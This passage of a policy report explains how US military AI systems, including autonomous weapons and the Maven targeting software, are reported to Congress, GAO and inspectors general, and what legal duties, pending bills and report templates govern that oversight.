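# Reporting on military AI systems to legislators and inspectors general

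## Who oversees military AI and what they can demand

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort imagery, summarize intelligence, propose targets and, in some weapons, choose what to strike. Commanders must answer for these uses both to their superiors and to people outside the chain of command. In the United States, these outsiders are mainly members of Congress, who write laws and approve funding, and inspectors general, who audit and investigate their own department and report to both its head and Congress. Reporting on military AI means telling them what a system is, who approved it, how well it performs and what part it played in a particular decision.

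On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Two weeks later, House Democrats Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) and more than a hundred colleagues wrote to the Secretary of Defense. They asked whether the military had used the Maven Smart System, its main targeting software, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the target. They requested a written answer by 20 March.

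Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reported that the military had already confirmed, in general terms, that it was using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war. The leaders of the House Armed Services Committee knew little more. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that Mike Rogers, the committee's Republican chair, said he could not tell whether a person always approved strikes and was not looking for that level of detail. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat, said Congress needed a lot more information. Whether such questions are answered depends partly on the kind of system and partly on who asks.

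### The kinds of system

The US Department of Defense (the Department, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025) classifies weapons more by what the operator does than by how sophisticated the software is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the categories. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In the supervised version, an operator can watch and halt the engagement. Semi-autonomous weapons, which include many guided missiles, engage only targets that an operator has selected.

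The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised autonomous ones, such as those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack by firing at objects rather than people. Officials must document each finding that a weapon is exempt. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, according to the Congressional Research Service. An overseer can therefore ask for the approval, the exemption finding or the waiver. An approval no longer covers a weapon if its algorithms or intended targets later change substantially.

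Maven is a different kind of system, a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so three senior officials do not have to approve them. These systems can still have a large influence. According to Bloomberg reporting carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and before the Iran strikes it cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Officials involved in the Department's unreleased investigation said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, had relied on Maven too much and had expected it to flag stale intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its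 software was at fault. The officials are anonymous and Palantir is defending itself, but their accounts suggest asking where a decision-support system's data came from, who checked its output, and how much time that person had.

General-purpose language models are also hard to oversee because they have no single task. A source told The Independent that Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven uses, helps staff get through large volumes of intelligence reports and does not decide what to strike. Another user could ask the same model to draft a plan or check a legal memo. An overseer can learn little about any of these uses from the model's approval. Even whether a model is in use can be hard to establish. NOTUS relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Anthropic's software in planning the Iran strikes after senior officials had announced a ban on the company.

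The same software can also move between categories. Vehicle Finder, a hypothetical image-recognition tool, marks vehicles in drone footage. Used by an analyst, it is a decision-support system, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. If engineers connect it to a munition that attacks whatever the tool marks, with no further action by an operator, it becomes part of an autonomous weapon system and needs senior review. An overseer who is told that Vehicle Finder "is not an autonomous weapon" still does not know whether it marks the right vehicles.

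### Congress and its auditors

Most military reports go to the four congressional defense committees. The House and Senate armed services committees write the yearly defense authorization act, which sets policy and creates most reporting duties. The defense subcommittees of the two appropriations committees decide how much money each program gets. None of the four approves individual weapons or strikes. They can propose to ban a program, fund it or attach conditions to it, but the full Congress must agree.

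A committee can get information by holding hearings and issuing subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The chair controls the agenda and usually the subpoenas, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains. On the House Oversight Committee, for instance, the chair only has to consult the senior minority member before issuing a subpoena, which is little real limit according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Minority members can write letters, as they did in March about Minab, but no law required the Secretary to answer that letter.

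Subpoenas are a limited tool in defense oversight. Head Topics' *Adam Smith on Congress's Weakened Oversight and the Need for Transparency* reports that Smith, after some 30 years on the Armed Services Committee, told an interviewer he was not sure it had ever subpoenaed anybody. A committee also cannot enforce a subpoena alone. If an official refuses, the chamber can vote to hold that official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a civil suit may take years.

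Committees have more practical leverage through funding. In June 2026, senators of both parties added a clause to their draft defense authorization act that would limit the Secretary's office to 25% of its travel funds until he submits several unredacted investigations of civilian harm, including the one on Minab, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The softer House bill would require the Minab report within 30 days of its completion, which lets the Department determine when the 30 days begin. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been all but complete for months, yet in October a Pentagon official still called it ongoing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Senate clause avoids this problem because its spending limit applies until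 the investigations are submitted.

The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies, including those inside the Department, and draft the annual law authorizing their budgets. The executive must by statute keep the committees fully and currently informed of intelligence activities. They too can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and have the same trouble enforcing the subpoenas. Their work overlaps with the defense committees' work when a targeting tool uses intelligence data. In a letter to the Secretary about Minab, Senator Kaine (2026) repeated the allegation that the Department had relied on outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, even though an analyst had raised doubts as early as 2019. A committee that examined only Maven could miss an error introduced before Maven entered the chain.

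Congress relies on the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to audit the executive branch in detail. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* gives GAO's head, the Comptroller General, a right to agency information and allows inspection of agency records to get it. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can send a written demand to the agency's head, who has 20 days to respond. After that, the Comptroller General can go to court, though not over records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. This exception could matter a lot for targeting software. GAO's findings are not binding, so the agency or Congress decides whether to act on its recommendations.

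### The inspector general

The Department's inspector general has a broader right to records than GAO but is more exposed to dismissal. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the President nominates inspectors general and the Senate confirms them, without regard to party. The President can also dismiss them, and President Trump dismissed the Department's inspector general in January 2025.

The U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General* gives an inspector general timely access to all records available to the department that relate to the programs under review. Other laws do not override this right unless Congress has passed one that expressly names the inspector general and limits the access. A department therefore cannot withhold records just because they are classified.

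The inspector general can subpoena documents and data that only a contractor holds under the U.S. Code. With commercial AI, these may include the logs an investigator most wants. The Department's inspector general can also subpoena witnesses, such as a vendor's engineers, after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. The inspector general must use other procedures to obtain testimony from federal employees. Service members, like civilian employees, may bring complaints to the inspector general, and the law forbids their superiors from punishing them for doing so.

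Twice a year, the inspector general summarizes the office's work, and the Secretary sends the summary to the armed services committees and other oversight committees in Congress. The inspector general reports any particularly serious or flagrant problem to the Secretary immediately, and the Secretary must send that report to Congress within seven days, with any comments of his own.

In most departments the head may not stop an inspector general's audit or investigation, under the general rule in the U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* chapter. The Department of Defense is an exception. Its inspector general works under the Secretary's authority, direction and control whenever an audit, investigation or subpoena requires access to information on any of five subjects that the U.S. Code lists:

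- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence matters
- counterintelligence matters
- ongoing criminal investigations by other parts of the Department that relate to national security
- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

The Secretary may bar the inspector general from starting or finishing work that involves such information, seeing the material, or issuing a subpoena for it, if he determines that national security requires it. An inquiry into AI-assisted targeting would almost certainly involve the first two subjects, so the exception applies to much of the oversight discussed here.

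The safeguard is that the inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days that the Secretary has used the power to block an inquiry, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to send his reasons. Congress learns that he blocked the inquiry, but not what it would have found. Congress gets no notice if an inspector general expects a refusal and never opens the inquiry. When an inquiry does go ahead, the inspector general can recommend that the Department withdraw or repair a system but cannot order it to do so.

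### The test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office) judges whether US weapons work in realistic conditions. It belongs to the Department but also reports to Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, it oversees the standards for operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, sets standards for the data that programs collect after fielding, and evaluates whether weapons under its oversight have been tested rigorously enough. It also approves operational test plans for major programs and others designated for its oversight, which gives it considerable control over how a service tests them.

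The test office has no vote on fielding. Its director is not among the officials who approve autonomous weapons, although the office has a representative in the working group that advises them. The office may never review a small program that nobody has designated for oversight. For example, if a single command bought the hypothetical Vehicle Finder as a software subscription, the office might have no evaluation to give Congress.

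### Unclassified reports and classified annexes

Much of what these overseers want to know is secret. When Congress orders a report by law, it usually requires the Department to submit it in unclassified form but allows a classified annex. Officials then decide, passage by passage, what could damage national security if it became public. The main text can circulate freely, though the Department does not always publish it. The annex goes separately, by courier or secure network, to a protected room where the committee keeps its secret papers and readers must leave their phones outside.

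Members of Congress may read classified material because of their office, without a background investigation, though House members must first sign an oath of secrecy. Committee staff need a security clearance and a reason to see the particular document. Each committee's rules govern access for members who do not sit on it. For some of the most closely guarded programs, the Secretary of Defense may waive normal reporting and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. GAO's auditors and the inspector general's investigators also need the right clearances.

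The main text of a report on the invented Vehicle Finder might state that Central Command uses the tool, who approved it and whether it passed its tests. The annex would list where the tool operates and the conditions in which it fails, because an enemy could exploit both. A member who read in the annex that the tool often misses vehicles under snow could raise this in a closed session but not in a public hearing. The annex exists to give the committees secret findings, so secrecy alone is not a reason to withhold one. In July, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the Department asking for the "complete and unredacted" Minab investigation.

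### The committees after the November 2026 elections

Republicans lead all four defense committees until 3 January 2027. Rogers chairs House Armed Services, Roger Wicker chairs Senate Armed Services, Ken Calvert chairs the House defense appropriations subcommittee, and Mitch McConnell chairs its Senate counterpart. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Smith as next in line to chair House Armed Services, Jack Reed for Senate Armed Services, and Betty McCollum for the House subcommittee. The Senate subcommittee chair is open because the senior Democrat there, Chris Coons, may move to the Foreign Relations Committee. The National's *Who's in and who's out of US foreign policy circles* (2026) also predicts that Smith and Reed will take over, but no appointment is official until the new Congress meets.

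Smith and McCollum both signed the March letter on Minab. As chairs they could call the officials concerned to a hearing, and Smith has said he may have to use subpoenas. He also wants to restore his committee's subcommittee on oversight and investigations. The clauses that would force the release of the Minab report will expire with both bills if Congress does not enact a final defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 before 3 January. Committee staff were still negotiating the act in mid-November.

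## Reports and notices that US law requires

Recent defense authorization acts require the Department of Defense to report certain information about autonomous weapons to Congress, whether or not a member asks. The three main requirements apply when the Department changes Directive 3000.09, reviews a weapon under it, or waives that review. These reports don't cover systems outside the directive, however much those systems influence a strike.

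### Which weapons need senior review

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive, including its rules on design, testing and training, does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, mines, unexploded ordnance, or anything that is not a weapon. Section 396 of title 10 of the U.S. Code sets a separate notice requirement for cyber weapons.

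Other weapons must follow those rules but do not need senior review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and the defenses of bases and crewed vehicles. They also cover supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels by firing at objects, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming electronics. The services must still test all these weapons realistically, review their legality and design them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase is flexible, and the Congressional Research Service explains that it requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually.

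An exemption depends on how the Department intends to use the weapon. A guided missile with even one autonomous mode needs senior review, and a commander who wants to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption must get approval first. An overseer who receives an exemption finding should therefore compare the use it describes with how units use the weapon.

For a weapon that does need review, the complete file contains six approvals from four officials. Two of the officials approve the weapon both before formal development and before fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering also approves it before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment approves it before fielding.

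Decision-support systems mostly fall outside this process because the directive's definitions concern the weapon that engages the target. Suppose Maven proposes a building as a target, and an officer accepts and launches a guided missile. The missile is exempt because a person selected the target, and the directive does not cover Maven. No senior official therefore needs to review the two together beforehand.

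*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to change this by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also sees a gap in the definitions but favors updating rather than replacing them. The wording of any change would matter a lot, because a definition limited to software that "decides" might still leave out a tool like Maven, which only proposes targets.

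### The revision due in September 2026

The Department had a chance to settle the question this year. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update was to account for rapid AI development and ensure that the Department adopts systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum did not specify which definitions or exemptions to change.

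The President issued the memorandum on 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. There appears to be no public report of a revised directive as of early December, though the Department could have issued one without announcing it. Unless it has, the 2023 version still governs reviews.

The revision could change what the Department reports to Congress, because Congress tied the reporting duties to the directive, which the Department can rewrite itself. Maven could appear in the yearly lists if the Department added targeting software to the definition of an autonomous weapon, and weapons would drop off the lists if it widened an exemption. Congress would get a briefing on either change but would not vote on it.

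The memorandum also created reporting duties inside the executive branch. It set the same 90-day deadline for a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, which must include reporting requirements. It also told agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's AI policy. An agency head who grants a temporary exception must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The White House also calls this process a waiver, but it is separate from waivers of weapon reviews. Congress is not among the recipients of these reports, so a committee that wants them has to ask for them.

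### The duties tied to the directive

The oldest duty is in U.S. Congress' *FY2024 National Defense Authorization Act, Section 251* (2023). Within 30 days of modifying Directive 3000.09, the Secretary of Defense must brief the defense committees on what changed and why. The law requires no written report, so a committee that wants a record should ask for the new text and a written explanation.

Section 251 also names only Directive 3000.09, while the two later laws cover any successor to it. If the Department cancels the directive and issues a new one under another number, it could argue that section 251 no longer requires a briefing. However, it kept the same number when it replaced the original 2012 directive in 2023.

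The most informative duty is in U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*. The Secretary must send the defense committees a report on lethal autonomous weapons every year. The first was due by 31 December 2025, and the requirement ends on 31 December 2029. Each report must list:

- weapons that senior officials have approved for use under the directive, with the dates
- weapons that have received a waiver, with the dates
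- weapons under review
- weapons that officials reviewed and did not approve

The main text must be unclassified, but the Secretary may add a classified annex. In the 2026 act, Congress extended the last three lists to legal reviews, so the report must now include any weapon that has not completed its legal review or did not pass it.

These four lists omit exempt weapons, because nobody submits them for senior review. They might also omit weapons that officials have approved for development but have not yet begun to review for fielding. The law calls for a report on "approval and deployment", but it does not require the lists to show where units have deployed a weapon, how many they have or how well it works. A short list could mean that the United States has few autonomous weapons or that most of them qualify for an exemption.

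Congress let the Secretary decide how far back the first report should go. He could start from the 2012 directive, the 2023 version or some other date. Readers should check the start date before treating the report's lists as a full inventory.

Before the law passed, officials said little in public about which weapons had gone through review or what the outcome was, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments*. The Congressional Research Service updated its primer on 26 March 2026, almost three months after the first report was due. The primer describes the duty to report but does not mention whether a report arrived. It still states that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. The committees may still have the report, because section 1066 requires an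 unclassified main text but does not require anyone to publish it. Staff of the four committees can check their own files, but members outside those committees would have to ask a committee or the Department.

The third duty concerns waivers. It comes from U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, and is now section 130g of title 10. Within 30 days of issuing a waiver under the directive, the Secretary must notify the defense committees in writing. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver is likely to last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. Unlike the yearly reporting duty, this one has no end date. It also covers non-lethal weapons, so the Department may have to notify Congress of a waiver that it can leave out of the yearly lists.

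Committees receive the notice after the decision, when units may already have been using the weapon for a month. The Secretary does not have to say what tests the weapon has passed or whether the waiver comes with conditions, so committees should ask about both.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the law does not require an update when a waiver lasts longer than expected, or regular updates on a waiver with no end date. Each yearly report after the first covers only the time since the previous one, so an old waiver can remain in force without appearing in later reports. They suggest that Congress require a notice of every extension and periodic updates on open-ended waivers.

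### A waiver in 2027

An invented case shows how the deadlines fit together. Engineers connect the fictional Vehicle Finder tool to a munition that attacks whatever the tool marks. On 1 March 2027, the Deputy Secretary waives the senior review because of an urgent military need and expects the waiver to last a year. The Department submits its yearly reports on 31 December.

| Date | Event | What the defense committees must receive |
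|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Deputy Secretary issues the waiver | Nothing yet |
| 31 March 2027 | The 30 days end | Written notice with the reason, a description and the expected duration |
| 31 December 2027 | The yearly report is due | The weapon's name and the date of the waiver |
| 1 March 2028 | The Department extends the waiver | No express duty to send an update |
| 31 December 2028 | The next yearly report is due | A list that need not include the 2027 waiver |

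A late report would change this sequence. If the Department did not submit its 2026 report until 15 March 2027, the waiver of 1 March would belong in that report. The 2027 report would cover only the period after 15 March and could omit the waiver, so a reader who checked only that report for 2027 waivers would miss it. It is safer to keep every waiver notice and ask each year which waivers are still in force.

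If analysts used the hypothetical Vehicle Finder only to mark vehicles in drone footage, none of these dates would apply. The Department would not have to notify Congress under these laws, even if the tool's marks led to hundreds of strikes.

### Assessments of AI models

The 2026 act provides for some scrutiny of decision-support systems. According to Basumallik and colleagues, section 1533 requires a team led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer, who oversees AI across the Department, to create a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover a model's performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with the Department's ethical principles. How deep an assessment goes should depend on the risk of the use. This makes sense for general-purpose language models, since drafting a memo and helping to choose targets carry very different risks.

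The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework. The Department must then assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. It must brief the defense committees within 30 days of each important milestone. The first milestone was the creation of the team, due by 1 June 2026, so the first briefing should have taken place by 1 July.

Congress set no performance thresholds of its own. Basumallik and colleagues accept that thresholds written into law could soon be out of date, but they warn that the law's vague terms and long deadlines will make it hard to judge the team's progress. Developers release new models many times a year, and some of the models the Department uses today may be out of use before its first assessment is due.

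The definition of a major system is a bigger problem for overseers. It covers only systems that at least 500 people in the Department use each year, and it excludes those used solely for research or testing. Maven would probably qualify. The fictional Vehicle Finder would not qualify with forty users in one command, even if those analysts used it to find targets every day. The number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a targeting tool could do. A committee can ask the Department to apply the framework to smaller systems, but the law does not clearly require it.

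Other AI provisions in the 2026 act require more general information. The Department had to give the defense committees an update on security standards for AI systems by 16 June 2026 and a briefing on protected computing environments for AI experiments by 1 August. A steering committee on advanced AI must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and include a strategy for keeping appropriate human decision-making. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the Department had set up the committee, which was due by 1 April. The Department did not have to announce it, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it missed the deadline. A member of Congress who wants to know about a particular targeting tool will probably not find the answer in any of these reports.

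### The Coons-Reed bill

Several proposals for the fiscal 2027 act would put the review of autonomous weapons into law, so a Secretary could not rewrite it alone. The most detailed is the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from two Democratic senators, Coons and Reed (2026). It covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons and sorts both by risk. A weapon is Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 if the risk is moderate or high. An AI capability is Level 2 if it uses data protected by certain privacy laws, or if its failure would severely affect the mission it serves.

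The levels would have limited practical effect because weapons at both levels would go through the same review, and the only extra requirement for a Level 2 AI capability would be a privacy assessment. The test for AI capabilities also omits danger to civilians. If the invented Vehicle Finder marked a school bus as a military truck, the risk to the children would not by itself make the tool Level 2.

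The review would change more. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would verify a system before prototyping or formal development and, after consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, again before fielding. Only one official would have to agree at each stage, compared with three under the directive. The first verification would examine the design, including limits on the time and area of an engagement, risks to people and objects that are not targets, testing plans, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the Department would have to show that training and controls work, update the legal review, and set up monitoring for changes in data, use or surroundings.

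A verification would be valid for three years, after which the Department would have to review the system as if it had never deployed it. Weapons exempt under the directive would also need verification, unless one of the bill's own exceptions applied. A "substantially similar" variant could rely on the original verification. This could become a large loophole for software, because a vendor's update may look minor but still change which objects a system recognizes.

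One of the exceptions makes it unclear whether the bill would cover decision-support systems. Like the directive, the bill excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons. The Department could use this exception to keep Maven out of review, even though the review provisions expressly cover AI capabilities. Legislators who want targeting software reviewed would need to amend the text.

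Another exception would give the defense committees a say over individual weapons, which they do not have now. The Secretary could exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if he found it safer and more reliable for its purpose than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. He would have to notify the defense committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. The committees would need someone who could check the Secretary's safety comparison in that time, since the exemption would go through if they did nothing.

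The bill would also allow the Under Secretary to waive the updated legal review during a real conflict or for a compelling national interest. Section 130g covers waivers under Directive 3000.09 and its successors, so it might not require notice of this new kind of waiver. The Secretary would have to report every year until January 2037 on how he had administered the law, but the bill does not specify what the report must contain. A committee would learn more from the four lists that section 1066 already requires, but that requirement ends in 2029.

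### The Senate and House texts

The Senate Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, included much of this scheme in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text "largely tracks" the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial parts of another Democratic bill. The draft also has more provisions on human control, requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and switch to manual control. It would also require records of how systems select targets and a central collection of incident reports.

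The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes the provision as putting the Department's existing review process into law. That is hard to reconcile with the Coons-Reed bill, which would replace three approvals with one at each stage. The two descriptions also do not make clear whether the act kept the three-year limit, the 30-day objection and the yearly report to 2037. Anyone relying on these features would need to check the text of the act.

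Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the directive's waiver process, so its effect on waivers is also uncertain. If the final law required a review without allowing waivers, the Deputy Secretary probably could not use the directive to skip it. Basumallik and colleagues see a risk that detailed rules will become too rigid, and suggest having the rules expire after one or two years so that Congress would have to reconsider them.

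The Coons-Reed bill would require the test office to ensure realistic testing of every covered system, even in programs not designated for its oversight. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate draft would give the office a similar role, but that the Department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. With that budget, the office would struggle to test small programs that it does not review now.

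The House bill gives the Department more freedom to write the rules. Its section 1513 covers systems that influence the use of force, a phrase broad enough to include decision-support systems. (Section 1513 of the 2026 act is a different provision, on AI security.) Basumallik and colleagues report that the House bill would require the Department to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, within a year. The updated policy would need procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force, including when an AI-enabled system is involved.

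Such procedures would help answer House Democrats' question about whether a person had verified the Minab target. But Congress would not automatically receive the answer, and a committee would still have to ask for the names and records in a particular case.

The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House and Senate must still agree on one text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identified total defense spending as the main obstacle in mid-November, followed by the response to possible new military action against Iran. Senator Kaine, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected the act and the defense spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The AI provisions may therefore have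 to wait for agreement on issues that have little to do with AI.

Congress was still negotiating on 28 November, when Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*, urged members to examine the deal more closely. No final text appears to have come out by 4 December. The new proposals, like the clauses on the Minab report, will lapse if Congress does not pass the act before 3 January. The duties in sections 251, 1066 and 1061 will continue either way, and the second yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons is due on 31 December 2026.

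## What a status report on one system should contain

The yearly lists of lethal autonomous weapons leave out exempt weapons and all decision-support systems. The Department cannot report on the omitted systems until it knows it has them. It began compiling a full inventory of its AI in 2021, but the first version had large gaps.

### The inventory

In December 2020, Congress gave the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Department's central AI office, 120 days to list every AI activity, along with its funding and outside partners. The center delivered a list in April 2021. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found it incomplete, partly because it excluded classified activities and anything units pay for from operations and maintenance accounts, which cover day-to-day running costs. GAO explained that the center could not yet search all the budget papers for these activities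 by computer and could not estimate how many it had missed. If a command had bought the fictional Vehicle Finder as a subscription from its operations and maintenance account, the tool would not have been on the list.

The list had 685 entries. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) gives 215 for the Navy, 80 for the Air Force, 33 for the Marine Corps and about 125 for other defense organizations, which leaves roughly 232 for the Army. The center could not say what they all cost, because the defense budget has no separate line for AI. AI is usually part of another system, and the Department's information technology budget reporting rules exempt programs embedded in weapon systems. GAO surveyed 39 defense organizations and found that they did not define AI consistently.

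GAO made seven recommendations and had closed six as implemented by August 2026. One of the six asked for a roadmap to a complete inventory. The Department produced a roadmap after the White House budget office asked how the Department would track its AI investments, and GAO accepted it. The closed recommendation therefore shows that the Department has a plan for the inventory, but doesn't show that the inventory is complete.

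The recommendation still open is that the Department define who is responsible for what in its AI work. Officials now expect to finish in April 2027, five years after the audit. In October, GAO urged Congress to require the Department to do it, according to UA.News' *GAO*. In a separate review, GAO also told twelve civilian agencies to fully implement federal AI requirements, such as planning yearly updates to their inventories.

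GAO's October 2026 audit looked at individual projects and mentions more than 300 AI projects under development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The 2021 figure was about twice as large, but it counted budget accounts with some AI in them, so the two can't be compared directly. GAO questioned ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their system's requirements did not match the Department's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, if the people building a system do not know whether anyone will monitor it, whoever writes its status report will have trouble finding out.

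The program office that runs a system will probably have to write the report itself, because the central office can offer little help. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the central office's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and that in April the Department still had 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan to complete.

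### Published templates

GAO published an accountability framework for AI in June 2021, after consulting experts from government, industry, nonprofits and universities. Its four principles are governance, data, performance and monitoring. Governance includes clear goals, assigned responsibilities and risk management. The other three concern the quality of the data, whether the system meets its goals, and whether it continues to meet them. The framework also gives audit procedures, so a program office can see in advance what evidence auditors are likely to want.

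The Department included the four principles in its 2023 AI strategy, which helped close one of GAO's recommendations. But an inspector cannot tell from a strategy whether anyone monitors a particular tool. Because GAO wrote the framework for federal agencies in general, a report that applies it to a weapon should add the legal review, any approvals under Directive 3000.09, and the ways an enemy might try to fool the system.

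AI developers have templates of their own. In 2018, Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and several colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, its test results under different conditions, and its known limits. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release new models with longer documents called system cards, which also describe safeguards and tests for dangerous behavior.

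These cards are useful for a few parts of a status report, mainly the version, the maker and the developer's own tests. Their main weakness for military use is that the developer usually writes them about a general product. A committee could not learn from a card for Claude which intelligence reports Maven gives the model, or who checks its summaries before officers use them. The military version may also have different settings or safeguards from the public one. A public card cannot include the conditions in which a targeting tool fails.

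### The fields

A status report should begin with the system's name and version, so that readers know which software it describes. If the system contains several models, the report should give a version number for each. It should also name the maker, so that overseers know who may hold the logs and training data. When one company supplies the model and another builds the product around it, the report should name both.

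The report should state specifically what units may and may not do with the system, since "supports intelligence analysis" could describe anything from translating documents to proposing targets. It should also explain what could happen if the system is wrong. Under the previous administration, a White House framework gave officials a common category for this by identifying high-impact AI uses that needed extra scrutiny, but the June 2026 memorandum rescinded the policy behind the framework and did not replace it, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*.

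The human role is what a person does between the system's output and any action. Overseers need to know who reviews each output, what other information that person has, how much time they usually get, and whether they can stop what happens next, so it isn't enough to report that there is "a human in the loop".

Approvals show who accepted responsibility for the system, and the legal review shows whether lawyers examined the use being reported. Both need dates and version numbers, since an approval of last year's software may not cover this year's. For an autonomous weapon, the report should list the senior officials' approvals. If a decision-support system has no such approvals, the report should name the commander or official who allowed its use.

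The report should list the conditions in which the system was tested next to where and how widely it is used, so that readers can see whether the tests resemble the work. If the Department tested a tool over desert by day and units use it over cities at night, a legislator can see the problem without statistics such as error rates, which take more than one line to explain. Scale should include the number of users, the number of outputs the system produces, and how many of those outputs lead to action.

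The report should next describe changes since the last report and list every waiver still in force, however old. It should also cover incidents, including near misses, which are events that caused no serious harm but could foreseeably have done so. A report of zero incidents means little unless it also explains how staff record them. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a program to report, track and analyze AI incidents across the Department, but the proposal is not yet law.

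Cost should be a yearly total from all accounts, including computing, training and testing, because a system with a cheap license can still be expensive overall. The last field lists open audit recommendations, with the date of each and the date by which officials have promised to act.

The author won't have the information for some fields in the first report, and should write "unknown" in those and name the person who will find out. If nobody monitors the system, the author should say so, because a committee can do more with that fact than with a paragraph about the Department's commitment to monitoring.

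### A page for legislators and a file for inspectors

Legislators have little time for any one system. The number of reports that Congress requires from the Department each year rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to a GAO count cited in Fortune (2026). A report on one tool should therefore fit on a page and open with the decision it bears on, such as whether to fund an expansion, attach a condition or change a law, or with a note that no decision is pending. Technical detail can go in an attachment for committee staff.

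An inspector general needs evidence to check more than a clear summary. To verify that an analyst reviews every output, for example, an investigator will want the logs, the shift rosters, and a sample of cases that includes some in which the analyst disagreed with the tool. Each line of the summary should therefore cite a supporting record and name whoever keeps it. The evidence should cover failures as well as successes, because a file that officials assemble only to support the summary will tend to confirm it.

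The easiest way to serve both readers is to assemble the file first and write the page from it. This order matters more now that the Department uses AI to help write its mandatory reports, because a language model can produce a fluent page from little evidence. Officials told Fortune that AI has greatly reduced the time these reports take, but someone still has to trace each line back to a record and sign for it.

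### When to report, and what counts as a change

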